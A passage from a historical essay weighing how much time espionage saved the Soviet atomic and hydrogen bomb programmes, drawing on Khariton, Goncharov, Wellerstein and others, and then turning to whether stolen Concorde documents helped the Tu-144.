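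The invasion got Stalin the territory that Roosevelt had promised him, including the southern Kurils, whose seizure the Americans accepted. He then asked to occupy part of Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Only months earlier, the US War Department had considered letting the Soviets occupy the island. Truman bluntly refused on 18 August, and an article from the Wilson Center argues that having the bomb gave him the confidence to do so. Stalin hesitated, then called off the Hokkaido landing two days before it was due to begin.

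## How much time did espionage save the first Soviet bomb?

Historians' estimates of the time espionage saved range from nothing to about three years. Beria received a detailed plan of the American implosion bomb in October 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a copy, their first bomb, three years and ten months later, on 29 August 1949. Historians disagree about how much time the plan saved because the Soviet Union had no plutonium for a bomb during most of that period.

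### The shortage of uranium

Reactors turn uranium into plutonium, so the project needed uranium before anything else. *Trinity at Dubna*, Reed and Kramish's report on a 1996 reunion of the project's veterans, says the Soviet Union had about five tonnes in 1945. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor alone needed about 50 tonnes. The mines had only 565 workers in April 1945, including builders, and donkeys carried the ore out of the Pamir Mountains, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Shamberg's 2001 study of Russian publications. Little was available abroad either. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium.

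The Soviets overcame their uranium shortage in Germany, where specialists who followed the army found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds, part of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. Reed and Kramish give 45 tonnes, which may count only the uranium that went into F-1, the reactor Kurchatov started in Moscow on 25 December 1946. They say the captured uranium saved perhaps a year. That year doesn't count towards the value of the stolen design, because the Soviets seized the uranium in a defeated country, but it's about as long as some estimates of the time the design saved.

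The reactor that would produce plutonium for bombs needed another 150 tonnes of uranium. The Central Asian mines produced 66 tonnes in 1947, while East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland supplied 209. Boris Chirkov, who ran the Central Asian mines, recalled Stalin telling him that the country should have its own bomb in about five years. Kurchatov had assured the leadership that this was realistic if he could get uranium.

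### From the reactor to the core

Tens of thousands of prisoners helped build the government's plutonium complex at Chelyabinsk-40, in the Urals. Its reactor started in June 1948 but broke down several times. In January 1949 the operators had to shut it down for major repairs, and it did not run again until the end of March.

Getting the plutonium out was as difficult as making it. Each tonne of uranium from the reactor yielded only about 100 grams of plutonium. A bomb needed roughly five kilograms, so the chemists had to process at least 50 tonnes of highly radioactive uranium, and each tonne took more than 11 tonnes of nitric acid. They had expected their method to purify the plutonium a million-fold, but it achieved a factor of only 860, so they had to develop the process again. Liya Sokhina, a chemist at the plant, told the 1996 reunion that only 40% of the plutonium metal was left after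 the parts were shaped. Small fires blew plutonium dust into the rafters, and she had collected it with a broom, without a mask or gloves.

The bomb's designers worked at KB-11, a secret laboratory 400 kilometres from Moscow, later known as Arzamas-16. They also fell behind schedule, but they finished before the plutonium workers did:

| Date | Plutonium | Bomb design |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 1946 | Engineers begin designing the production reactor | The government sets up KB-11 |
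| December 1946 | The experimental reactor starts | |
| February 1948 | | The government accepts that the main parts are late and sets a new deadline of March 1949 |
| June 1948 | The production reactor starts | |
| July 1948 | | Designers settle the mass of the plutonium charge |
| December 1948 | The chemical plant receives its first irradiated uranium | |
| January 1949 | The reactor shuts down for repairs | Designers solve the last design problems and begin a long series of tests |
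| June 1949 | Enough plutonium exists for one bomb | |
| Early August 1949 | Metalworkers finish the core | |
| 29 August 1949 | | The bomb explodes on a tower in Kazakhstan |

Using uranium-235 would not have produced a bomb sooner. In 1948 the new gaseous diffusion plant could enrich uranium to only 75%, but the bomb needed 94%. Beria gave the plant's engineers three months to fix this and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning food for prison. Even so, the enriched uranium was not ready for a bomb until 1951.

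According to Reed and Kramish, the United States took 31 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first bomb test, and the Soviet Union took 32. If the time needed had depended mainly on the design, the Soviet Union should have been much faster, because it already had one.

### Why Beria wanted a copy

Stalin and his aides doubted that Soviet scientists could create an original design that worked, according to Shamberg. The Americans had already exploded their bomb. In 1992 Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of it and that any other course would have been "inadmissible". He said timing mattered most because whoever had atomic weapons dictated political conditions.

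Fear also played a part. Veterans told Khariton and the physicist Yuri Smirnov that Beria kept a list of participants, grouped by importance, and that the top group would receive the highest civilian decoration if the test succeeded, while Beria would have them shot if it failed. The story is second-hand, but Beria's behaviour on the day of the test fits it. He telephoned a physicist at the observation post who had watched an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946 and asked whether the explosion looked the same, a comparison he could make because the Soviet bomb was a copy.

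Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading physicist, wrote to Stalin in October and November 1945 asking to leave the project. He mainly complained about Beria's manner towards scientists, but the Federation of American Scientists reports that he also seems to have criticised the project for slavishly following Western ideas. He lost all his posts and spent about seven years under what amounted to house arrest.

Khariton's designers had a better design of their own. They began experiments on it in the spring of 1948, and in 1949 four of them reported calculations and experimental results in its favour. The bomb exploded on 24 September 1951 with about twice the force of the copy of the American design. Khariton and Smirnov put its weight at nearly half that of the copy, while Reed and Kramish say two-thirds the weight and half the diameter. Khariton and Smirnov also acknowledged that working on the American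 design had slowed down the Soviet one. The new weapons factory's first three copies of the American design were already obsolete when it delivered them in 1951. Copying therefore got Stalin an earlier test, but it may have delayed the weapon his air force could best use.

### Checking the stolen data

Kurchatov worried from the start that the spies' reports might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. Khariton and Smirnov write that the physicists decided to use the American design only after many experiments and calculations had shown it was authentic. The physicists had to measure how fast the detonation travelled through the explosives, what pressures it produced, how plutonium and uranium behaved under those pressures, and how readily their nuclei reacted with neutrons. An error in any of these measurements could have ruined the test.

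The stolen papers also had gaps. Shamberg writes that the designers had data on the nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it. Yet Greenglass had given the Soviets a sample of part of the triggering mechanism, so either the sample never reached the designers or they learned too little from it. Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled scientific intelligence in London during the war, told the 1996 reunion that practical know-how was much harder to transfer, and that it was virtually impossible to steal the details of reprocessing, metallurgy and weapon manufacture. That work was still holding up the bomb in 1949.

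Most of the scientists did not know they were checking stolen intelligence. Kurchatov received all of it and, with special permission, showed parts to Khariton and a few others. Everyone else received general instructions and had to justify each part of the design themselves. Many learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

Secrecy protected spies such as Fuchs, who passed on information from the British atomic centre at Harwell until 1949. It probably also made the checks more reliable, because physicists who didn't know the expected answer couldn't adjust their results towards it. But it made people spend months working out what their superiors already had on paper. The theft therefore saved less design work than the phrase "stolen blueprint" suggests. Its main benefit was that the few who had seen the papers could steer everyone else away from dead ends.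 Reed and Kramish remark that these leaders looked like geniuses to their subordinates because they always guessed right.

### The report that anyone could read

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the scale of the American effort and the main methods of producing fissile material, but left out the implosion design. By the end of the year, Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies in translation, and scientists on the Soviet bomb project used it as a textbook.

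Shamberg may give the report too much credit for the Soviet choice of gaseous diffusion as the main way to enrich uranium. Kurchatov had already concluded in July 1943, from 237 American reports supplied by the spies, that diffusion was the Americans' basic method. Twenty-nine of those reports dealt with diffusion, and another 29 with reactors of the type he went on to build.

Kurchatov could show the stolen papers to only a handful of people, but he did not have to hide the Smyth Report, and any engineer building a reactor could own a copy. The report therefore reduces the credit the spies deserve, mostly for production, which it covered in the most detail, and hardly at all for the design of the bomb.

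### A simple calculation

The first bomb needed both a finished design and a plutonium core. KB-11 opened in April 1946, and the core was ready three years and four months later, in August 1949. Suppose the plutonium would have arrived then even without espionage. If Soviet designers would have needed *N* years from April 1946 without the stolen plan, the theft saved *N* minus three and a third years, or nothing if *N* was less than three and a third.

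| Years needed for a Soviet design (*N*) | Design ready | Earliest bomb | Time saved by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 1949 | August 1949 | None |
| 4 | April 1950 | April 1950 | 8 months |
| 5 | April 1951 | April 1951 | 20 months |
| 6 | April 1952 | April 1952 | 32 months |

*N* was probably more than three, since the designers took two years and nine months to solve their problems even with the stolen plan, and a team without it is unlikely to have been quicker. Six is hard to justify, because Los Alamos designed the implosion bomb in about two years and four months without anyone else's plan, though with more people and better equipment. The Soviet designers also had a promising bomb of their own on paper by 1949, while spending most of their effort on the copy. Four or five years seems the most reasonable guess, which gives a saving of eight to twenty months.

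The weakest assumption is that the plutonium would have arrived in August 1949 without espionage. The spies also helped with the plutonium. In early 1943 their reports described its properties, and it soon became the preferred material for the Soviet bomb. They also warned Kurchatov about xenon poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. If Soviet engineers had discovered this only after building the production reactor, the core might have been months late. A six-month delay to the plutonium would not have changed the time saved if *N* was four or more, because the design would still have come later. If *N* was three, espionage would have saved six months instead of nothing.

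The calculation also leaves out the chance of failure. The first core used nearly all the plutonium from about a year of the reactor's operation. If an untried design had failed on the tower, the scientists would have had to wait for another core before trying again.

### What historians and participants say

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History summarizes the scholarship as finding that espionage saved six months to two years, which implies an *N* between just under four and a little over five. Shamberg cites several Russian publications that put the saving at one year, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The successful test of the Soviet design in September 1951 supports the earlier date, but the evidence is imperfect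 because the designers knew the American bomb by then and had also been building a copy of it.

Gordin thinks espionage may have saved no time, although it removed much uncertainty. He argues mainly that the shortage of uranium, the ruined industry and the competing demands of the civilian economy slowed the project most, and that the physicists had started on the theory in the middle of the war. The order in which things were finished supports him, but the dates do not show that a Soviet design would have been ready by August 1949. The two years and nine months spent on the copy suggest that it would not have been.

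The participants mostly argued about credit. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some former intelligence officers claimed to be the true fathers of the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version* (1993). *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), a companion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that they pointed to the work of Soviet nuclear physicists before 1941. Yet in 1994 they wrote that intelligence had played an "outstanding role" and had helped to guarantee the success of the first test. They argued that the intelligence papers were useless without scientists and industry able to act on them. Russia's foreign intelligence service eventually said much the same. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* quotes its deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, saying that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it. More recently, the historian Zhang argued in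 *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* that foreign experience, known mainly from intelligence reports, was as essential as the efforts of the Soviet government and scientists.

These memories are poor evidence of how much time espionage saved. Several speakers at the 1996 reunion insisted that they had not benefited from foreign intelligence, but Reed and Kramish ask how they would have known. The few who did know, such as Khariton, had reason to defend their colleagues' reputations, so Khariton's admission that the bomb was a replica is more convincing than his views on how much the spies contributed.

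American forecasts from the 1940s, many of which Gordin lists, are another rough guide to how long the bomb would have taken without espionage, because the forecasters did not explicitly allow for it. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that other countries could build a bomb in about five years, which meant 1951. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. Groves gave several estimates in the autumn of 1945, ranging from five to twenty years. He was further off than the physicists, probably because he knew more than anyone about the uranium shortage.

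The gap between these dates and 1949 doesn't show how much time espionage saved, because the forecasters also made other mistakes. Groves judged what the Soviet economy could do under normal conditions, and Gordin argues that he failed to foresee that Stalin could starve the civilian economy and take factories from Eastern Europe. Forecasters did not always say whether they were predicting a working reactor, a test or a stockpile. Many answered "five years" whatever year they were asked.

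### Did the earlier bomb make the Korean War more likely?

Some writers think the theft had much worse consequences than shortening the American monopoly by a few months. Stalin consented to North Korea's invasion of the South early in 1950, and it began on 25 June, ten months after the Soviet test. They argue that he would not have dared to consent without a bomb of his own, so the spies helped to bring about the war.

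If the theft saved only five or six months, Stalin would have had a bomb by early 1950 anyway, and the argument fails. If it saved eight to twenty months, he would have had to decide without one, and the argument could still hold, depending on how much the bomb mattered to him. He had very few. KB-11 assembled its first production models in 1950, then took them apart and stored them instead of giving them to the armed forces. The United States already had 50 bombs in 1948 and was building many more. Stalin could not have fought an atomic war in 1950, though he may have thought the Americans would be more careful with a country that had tested a bomb.

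The effect on Washington is easier to see. In his foreword to Shamberg's paper, the US Air Force colonel Raymond Franck writes that American planners had expected the monopoly to last about a decade. The Soviet test, the communist victory in China and the invasion of South Korea together led them to review their whole policy towards communism. The victory in China also complicates the argument about Stalin, because a communist China on North Korea's border gave him a separate reason to think an invasion could succeed. Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October 1949, less than five weeks after the Soviet test.

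## Did stolen hydrogen bomb ideas help or mislead Soviet scientists?

The first Soviet atomic bomb copied a weapon that had already exploded. Fuchs also gave Moscow ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse, but before anyone knew how to build one. The main idea, the classical Super, turned out to be unworkable, and Soviet scientists studied it for more than seven years without ever testing it. The theft still helped them, mainly because it led the government in 1948 to put more physicists on the problem. Within months, one of these physicists had thought of a different design.

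Much of the evidence comes from German Goncharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet programme in 1952 and worked on its first two-stage bomb, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate fusion stage. He says that *Thermonuclear Milestones*, his history of the work, relies on original documents for the Soviet side and published books and articles for the American side. He was plainly proud of his laboratory, which is a reason for caution, but he also quotes documents in which its best physicists missed the point of what Fuchs had sent them.

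### Why the classical Super failed

Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, but their positive charges repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. In September 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that a fission bomb might provide the heat (Goncharov, 1997, *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*). Teller pursued the idea for the next ten years.

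By the end of 1945, scientists at Los Alamos had a definite concept for a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb would heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium. Fusion there would heat the neighboring deuterium, and the burning would spread to the far end. A longer cylinder would give a bigger explosion, apparently without limit. Deuterium is very hard to ignite, so the designers planned to add some tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen that fuses with deuterium at a lower temperature. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, compare the tritium to lighter fluid used to start a fire.

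In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that the Super, Teller's hydrogen bomb design, would need far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made in reactors, and a reactor that makes one kilogram of it could make about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead. The United States would have had to give up many ordinary atomic bombs for each Super it built.

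Ulam and Fermi then found a worse problem. Even if the tritium lit one end of the cylinder, the deuterium would probably lose heat faster than the reactions could replace it, and the fire would go out. A computer calculation later that year supported them. Many years later, a more detailed calculation suggested that the burning might barely have sustained itself, but nobody had solved how to light it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong".

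The Americans found a workable design early in 1951. Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress a separate mass of fusion fuel, and Teller suggested that the bomb's radiation could do the compressing. Compressed fuel keeps its heat better and needs much less tritium. Fuchs knew about the classical Super, but he had left Los Alamos in June 1946 and could not have known about the 1951 design.

### What Fuchs and others reported

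Soviet intelligence began to hear about an American "superbomb" in 1945. Most of the reports were brief, but in September Fuchs supplied an outline of the classical Super, with a fission bomb, a tritium mixture and a cylinder of deuterium. He warned that all the schemes for igniting it were still "rather vague". The outline also contained data on how readily tritium fuses with deuterium, which did not appear in the open literature for another three and a half years, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. A separate report that year described a fission bomb that would squeeze and set off a second sphere of plutonium, but gave no indication of how to do this.

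Beria wanted a second opinion, so in November 1945 he sent the physicist Yakov Terletskii to Copenhagen to question the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had just come back from the United States. Bohr said he believed a superbomb made of some new substance was "unreal". The heads of the Soviet project did not quite believe him, but his answer strengthened their view that they should concentrate on the atomic bomb. In December they ordered only some measurements of fusion reactions. A small group in Moscow under the physicist Yakov Zel'dovich began theoretical work in June 1946.

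On 28 September 1947 Fuchs, by then working in Britain, met a new Soviet contact, Aleksandr Feklisov, in London. He wrongly told Feklisov that Fermi and Teller had in effect proved, around the beginning of 1946, that the superbomb would work. Feklisov was not a physicist, and his report gave only a rough idea of the design.

On 13 March 1948 Fuchs gave Feklisov written material that was much more detailed. It included a way of igniting the Super that Fuchs had devised in the spring of 1946 with the mathematician John von Neumann, who did not know that Fuchs was a spy. Radiation from the fission bomb would heat and compress a small amount of fuel rich in tritium, and neutrons from this fuel would then help ignite the main cylinder. The two men applied for a secret patent, which the United States still keeps classified, but Russian editors have published the version that Fuchs gave Feklisov.

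Fuchs and von Neumann's invention used radiation to compress fusion fuel, as the successful hydrogen bomb design does, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, who has studied the Russian text, calls it radiation implosion only in a limited sense. Fuchs and von Neumann wanted a better igniter for the classical Super, and seem to have valued the invention mostly because it would save scarce tritium. In the successful design, radiation compresses the main charge of fuel, so the burning doesn't have to travel along a cylinder. Wellerstein thinks abandoning the travelling burn was a bigger step than using radiation. Goncharov rates the invention more highly, as the prototype of the later American design, but he also points out that the 1948 papers assumed the main cylinder would burn.

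### Tamm's group and the layered bomb

Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a translation in April 1948, and it alarmed them. On 10 June the government ordered KB-11, the bomb laboratory, to study the hydrogen bomb. It also gave the Physics Institute in Moscow 48 hours to set up a theoretical group under Igor Tamm. Andrei Sakharov was one of the group's members.

Tamm's group was assigned to check the Zel'dovich group's calculations on the classical Super, which Soviet scientists called the Tube. Its members were not allowed to read the stolen papers. In September and October 1948 Sakharov thought of a different design, a bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Neutrons from the fusion reactions would split uranium nuclei, and the heat of the explosion would make the uranium layers squeeze the fusion fuel between them. He called it the Sloika, after a cheap layered pastry.

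Teller had proposed a bomb very similar to Sakharov's, the Alarm Clock, at the end of August 1946. Fuchs had left Los Alamos ten weeks earlier, so he is unlikely to have reported it, and Goncharov treats Sakharov's idea as independent. Another member of the group, Vitaly Ginzburg, proposed a solid compound of lithium and deuterium as the fuel. An intelligence report of October 1947 had mentioned lithium, but Ginzburg was not allowed to see it.

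One stolen item did help the group a little. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see the intelligence data on tritium. Two officials objected that this would show the papers to "extra" people, and suggested sending the figures without naming their source. Tamm received them on 27 April. Ginzburg learned from them that tritium and deuterium fuse many tens of times more readily than he had assumed, which made his lithium fuel far more attractive. Similar data had appeared in the American journal *Physical Review* twelve days before Tamm received the figures, so Ginzburg could have learned this from a library.

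The Soviet Union tested the layered bomb on 12 August 1953. It exploded with a force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, roughly 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it. About a fifth of the energy came from fusion. Bethe, who led the American analysis of the debris, called it "a glorified booster", meaning a fission bomb with some help from fusion. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, trace the dismissive tone of many American accounts partly to politics, because Teller and Bethe were arguing at the time about whether the United States had fallen behind. They agree that the design was hard to scale up, because ordinary explosives could not compress a much larger version well enough, and a version in the megaton range (a million tons of TNT) would have needed a lot of expensive material.

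### Did Fuchs give the Soviets the two-stage bomb?

In the popular version of the story, the ideas Fuchs stole helped Soviet scientists build the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* lists plans for the unfinished bomb among the secrets he passed on, although it also reports new evidence against the story. Teller argued more carefully in 1952 that the step from the ideas of 1946 to the successful design was fairly small, and that Fuchs had worked on one of the important ideas. If Teller was right, Soviet scientists might have taken that step before the Americans did.

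Soviet documents show that the designers did not make use of Fuchs's remarks on radiation for six years. In May 1948 Khariton listed them as physically significant but "so far not quite clear". His report of December 1950 concentrated on a simpler arrangement. Goncharov explains in *The Race Accelerates* that the designers expected the shock of the fission bomb to ignite the tritium mixture well enough without radiation. They kept Fuchs's more complicated scheme as a backup and did not analyse it.

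On 14 January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a sketch of a two-stage bomb, with a fission bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like a layered bomb at the other. They expected hot gas from the fission bomb to compress the second stage. They noted that radiation carried more than half the energy at the start of the explosion, but wrote "We disregard the first period". By then Zel'dovich had been allowed to read Fuchs's 1948 material for more than five years, and Sakharov had probably known its main ideas since June 1949.

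They or their colleagues saw the value of radiation in March or April 1954, and the Soviet Union tested the resulting bomb on 22 November 1955. Its designers halved its power to protect people living nearby, and it still produced 1.6 megatons.

Anyone who had understood Fuchs's idea is very unlikely to have written the January memo. Wellerstein and Geist add that Soviet scientists were still unsure after 1954 whether American bombs worked on the same principle, which makes an undiscovered second spy unlikely too. They also argue that the security services would have taken credit for the hydrogen bomb if they could, because this would have discredited Sakharov. This would be a weak argument by itself, since intelligence services often keep quiet to protect their sources. But former officers did claim credit for the atomic bomb in the 1990s, and the documents give them no basis for a similar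 claim about the hydrogen bomb.

Fuchs's papers may still have played a part in the spring of 1954. Nobody recorded who had the idea first. Lev Feoktistov, who worked closely with Zel'dovich, remembered that rumour credited Zel'dovich, Sakharov, both or someone else, and that neither man ever confirmed any of these versions to him. They may have been modest, or unable to discuss the question without mentioning secret papers. One of them could have half-remembered a page he had read in 1948 and only in 1954 seen what it was for.

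Even so, the page would have been of little use without the later work. The Americans needed nearly five years to get from the same idea to a working design, though they had its authors' notes and the help of von Neumann and Teller.

### How much time did the classical Super cost them?

Bethe took almost the opposite view to Teller's, writing in 1952 that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". If so, he added, Americans could only be happy that the Soviets had wasted a great deal of effort.

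Soviet scientists wasted effort on the Tube. Zel'dovich's group started on it in 1946, and by the end five groups in different institutes had worked on the calculations. KB-11 decided to give it up only in December 1953, after Zel'dovich's group and another had shown that the burning could not spread. The Americans had reached the same conclusion three years earlier, but Fuchs, who had given the Soviets the flawed idea, had confessed some months before that and could not tell them it was wrong.

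The loss was smaller than these dates suggest, because the Tube was never the only Soviet project. In February 1950 the government ordered work on both designs but put the layered bomb first. Fuchs also can't take all the blame for the Tube. The physicist Yakov Frenkel, who knew nothing of the intelligence reports, had suggested in September 1945 that a fission bomb could set off fusion. A cylinder of deuterium is a fairly natural next idea for a physicist, and Teller had it without help from spies.

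The Soviets also made their own mistakes. After the test of August 1953, Sakharov promised a much more powerful single-stage bomb, and in November the government ordered KB-11 to develop it. KB-11's theorists soon saw little future in the design, but the order stood, so they spent time on a bomb they never tested while they were looking for a two-stage one.

The layered bomb, by contrast, helped them reach the two-stage bomb. Wellerstein and Geist argue that the sketch of January 1954 shows how. The designers could not compress a big layered bomb with ordinary explosives, so they tried a fission bomb instead, and the layered bomb became the second stage. They already had a factory for the lithium fuel and a method for calculating how the layers behaved. So the group set up in 1948 to check the stolen design contributed more to the final weapon than the design itself did.

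### News that the Americans were working on it

Wellerstein concludes that the stolen papers mattered most as evidence that the Americans were serious. They did not save any design time that he can identify, but they convinced Soviet leaders that the hydrogen bomb deserved a programme. The order of events supports him, though some of the news that moved the Soviet government was public:

| Date | What Moscow learned | How the Soviet side responded |
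|---|---|---|
| September–October 1945 | Fuchs's outline of the Super; a British physicist's public claim that bombs a hundred times stronger were possible | Bohr questioned; a few measurements ordered |
| March 1948 | Fuchs's detailed material | Orders of June 1948; Tamm's group |
| 31 January 1950 | President Truman's public announcement of work on the hydrogen bomb | Order of 26 February 1950 to build one |
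| November 1952 | The first American two-stage test, known as Mike | Beria demands every effort on the layered bomb |
| March 1954 | A second and larger American test, known as Bravo | Discovery of compression by radiation, in March or April |

Fuchs's information was partly wrong. He had told Feklisov that the Super was as good as proved, and Soviet leaders took his 1948 papers as direct evidence that the Americans might be about to make major advances. Stalin's government therefore set up a programme to catch up. In fact, the American work consisted mostly of theoretical studies, and Truman had not yet made a decision about the bomb.

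The 1948 orders required scientists only to find out whether such a bomb was possible. The Soviet government decided to build one in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman publicly announced that the United States was working on one. If Truman's announcement would have led the Soviet government to create Tamm's group anyway, the theft brought the group's work forward by about twenty months. The theft probably saved no more time than that, and may have saved less, since the government was slow to act even after it had the group's first results.

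The Soviet scientists also learned from the Bravo test, without any spying. According to Goncharov, it convinced them that the Americans had found an efficient way to build very large bombs. The Soviet scientists had just proved that the Tube would not work and were learning that the single-stage bomb had little future, which left a two-stage design.

### Could the fallout have told them more?

Hirsch and Mathews think that fallout from American tests revealed more to the Soviets than Fuchs did. A hydrogen bomb releases enormous numbers of neutrons, which turn heavy nuclei into unusual isotopes. A good chemist can tell from the proportions of these isotopes in the debris that the fuel was under extreme compression when it burned. Bethe told them that this compression was the "key to the whole business" and that Sakharov could easily have worked it out from the Mike test of 1 November 1952.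 Bethe thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet test of 1955 were about the right interval.

Bethe said British scientists had told him they got the idea for their hydrogen bomb from debris that the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. The scientist and government adviser Vannevar Bush had urged the secretary of state to postpone the Mike test, partly because he thought it would help the Soviet programme.

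Hirsch and Mathews admit they do not know whether the Soviets used the fallout, and Bethe said he couldn't prove that they did. Soviet records that have come out since then count against the claim. A year after Mike, the Soviet government was ordering a bigger single-stage bomb. Soviet scientists also already had the idea that the debris could have given them. Sakharov had suggested in January 1949 that an extra plutonium charge might squeeze the layered bomb before it exploded, and the search for a two-stage design began in 1952, before Mike. Until 1954 they lacked a good way to do the squeezing, and the isotopes, at least as Hirsch and Mathews describe them, show that the fuel was compressed but not how.

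### The Fuchs case and Truman's two orders

Fuchs's confession also affected the American programme. He confessed in London on 27 January 1950, and four days later Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue its work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", as quoted by the Nuclear Museum. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

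But Truman was already under heavy pressure to act. The Soviet test of August 1949 had started the argument over the hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers opposed the bomb that autumn, while a paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* warned that Congress's atomic energy committee was preparing to take early action. Some of its members had just returned enthusiastic from a visit to Los Alamos. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, pressed for a crash programme, and Truman complained that the military were "blitzing" him into it, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. Britain did not announce the confession until a few days after Truman's order. Hirsch and Mathews leave open whether the confession affected the order, and it probably made little difference.

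The January order was also more limited than Truman's public statement made it sound. NonproArchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) summarises his letter to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, in which Truman told the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. The commission and the Defense Department were to decide the scale and pace of the work later.

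Six weeks later, in March, Truman ordered an all-out programme. By then the newspapers had reported that Fuchs might have told the Soviets about the hydrogen bomb, and Hirsch and Mathews write that the case "definitely influenced" this second order. They cite Teller's remark that Fuchs had an important influence on the decision, though Teller had wanted the programme for years. The claim is still plausible, because the Americans now had to assume that Soviet scientists had a four-year-old account of the Super and might be ahead. Soviet scientists did have that account, but within months Ulam's calculations began to show that the design it described would not work.

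The all-out programme still produced a weapon, partly thanks to Fuchs. The Americans planned a 1951 test, George, in which radiation from a fission bomb would ignite a little fusion fuel. Goncharov says they based the device on the invention of Fuchs and von Neumann. While they were preparing the test, Ulam brought Teller his idea about compression, and Teller combined it with the use of radiation, which he already knew from George. Fuchs's idea therefore clearly helped the Americans design their hydrogen bomb, but the evidence that it helped the Soviets design theirs is much weaker.

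## Did stolen Concorde documents help the Tu-144?

Soviet agents stole many documents about Concorde, but it is hard to find a part of the Tu-144 that clearly came from them. The two airliners look alike from a distance, but their engines, air intakes and cooling systems, where secret documents should have helped most, were very different. Popular accounts still treat the Tu-144 as a copy. Western newspapers called it "Konkordski" as soon as they saw it, and The Moscow Times' *Top 3 Successes of Soviet Economic Espionage* includes the case, headed "Copying the Concorde", alongside the atomic bomb.

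### Two programmes side by side

| Milestone | Tu-144 | Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | July 1963 | 1962 |
| First flight | 31 December 1968 | 2 March 1969 |
| First supersonic flight | 5 June 1969 | 1 October 1969 |
| First flight at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound | 26 May 1970 | 4 November 1970 |
| Entry into service | 26 December 1975, with mail and freight | January 1976, with passengers |
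| First passenger flight | 1 November 1977 | January 1976 |
| Last passenger flight | 1 June 1978 | 2003 |

The Soviet lead in the first few rows mostly shows that Concorde's builders waited to fly and the Soviets did not, though it is usually cited as evidence that the theft worked. *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde* (Klein, 2016) credits the spies both with letting the Soviets catch up and with getting them into the air first. But Concorde's builders had planned to fly in February 1968, and postponed several times to fix problems and test components. On that schedule, they would have beaten the Tu-144 by ten months. The Soviet government had decreed in 1963 that its aircraft must fly in 1968, and the crew took off on the last day of that year.

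The Soviet project also did not begin as a response to stolen drawings. According to Klein, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly ordered a supersonic airliner months before Britain and France signed their 1962 agreement to build Concorde. A Soviet magazine had published the concept in January 1962.

### What the spies took

The firmest evidence concerns Sergei Pavlov, who ran the Paris office of the Soviet airline Aeroflot and recruited informants in the Toulouse factory that built Concorde. France deported him in 1965, after its counter-intelligence officers found plans of the landing gear and anti-lock brakes on him. According to some accounts, he also had papers on the airframe. This evidence doesn't depend on a spy's claims, because the French recovered the documents. Those copies therefore probably never reached Moscow, though Pavlov may have sent others earlier.

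Klein also cites a declassified CIA report that two Czechoslovak priests helped smuggle microfilms of Concorde's plans in toothpaste tubes, which spies posing as tourists carried on the train from Ostend to Warsaw. In April 1967 a French court sentenced two men, who had both dressed as priests, to eight and four years for spying for Czechoslovakia. They are probably the same pair. The sentences are good evidence of spying, but the evidence for the toothpaste tubes is the CIA's report.

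Another French court sentenced Sergei Fabiew to twenty years in February 1978. He had worked with the GRU since 1962, and French investigators decoded a message in which Moscow congratulated him on obtaining the complete plans of Concorde. The conviction makes it very likely that he delivered something important, but the message is weaker evidence of what it was. "Complete plans" could mean anything from general drawings to a full design package.

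The largest claim is that an engineer code-named Ace handed over 90,000 pages in the 1970s, including designs for Concorde's engine, the Rolls-Royce Olympus 593 (Farber, 2023, *Professor Unmasks Russian Spy Who Stole the Secrets of Concorde*). It comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly copied the service's files and later defected to Britain. His papers are kept at the University of Cambridge.

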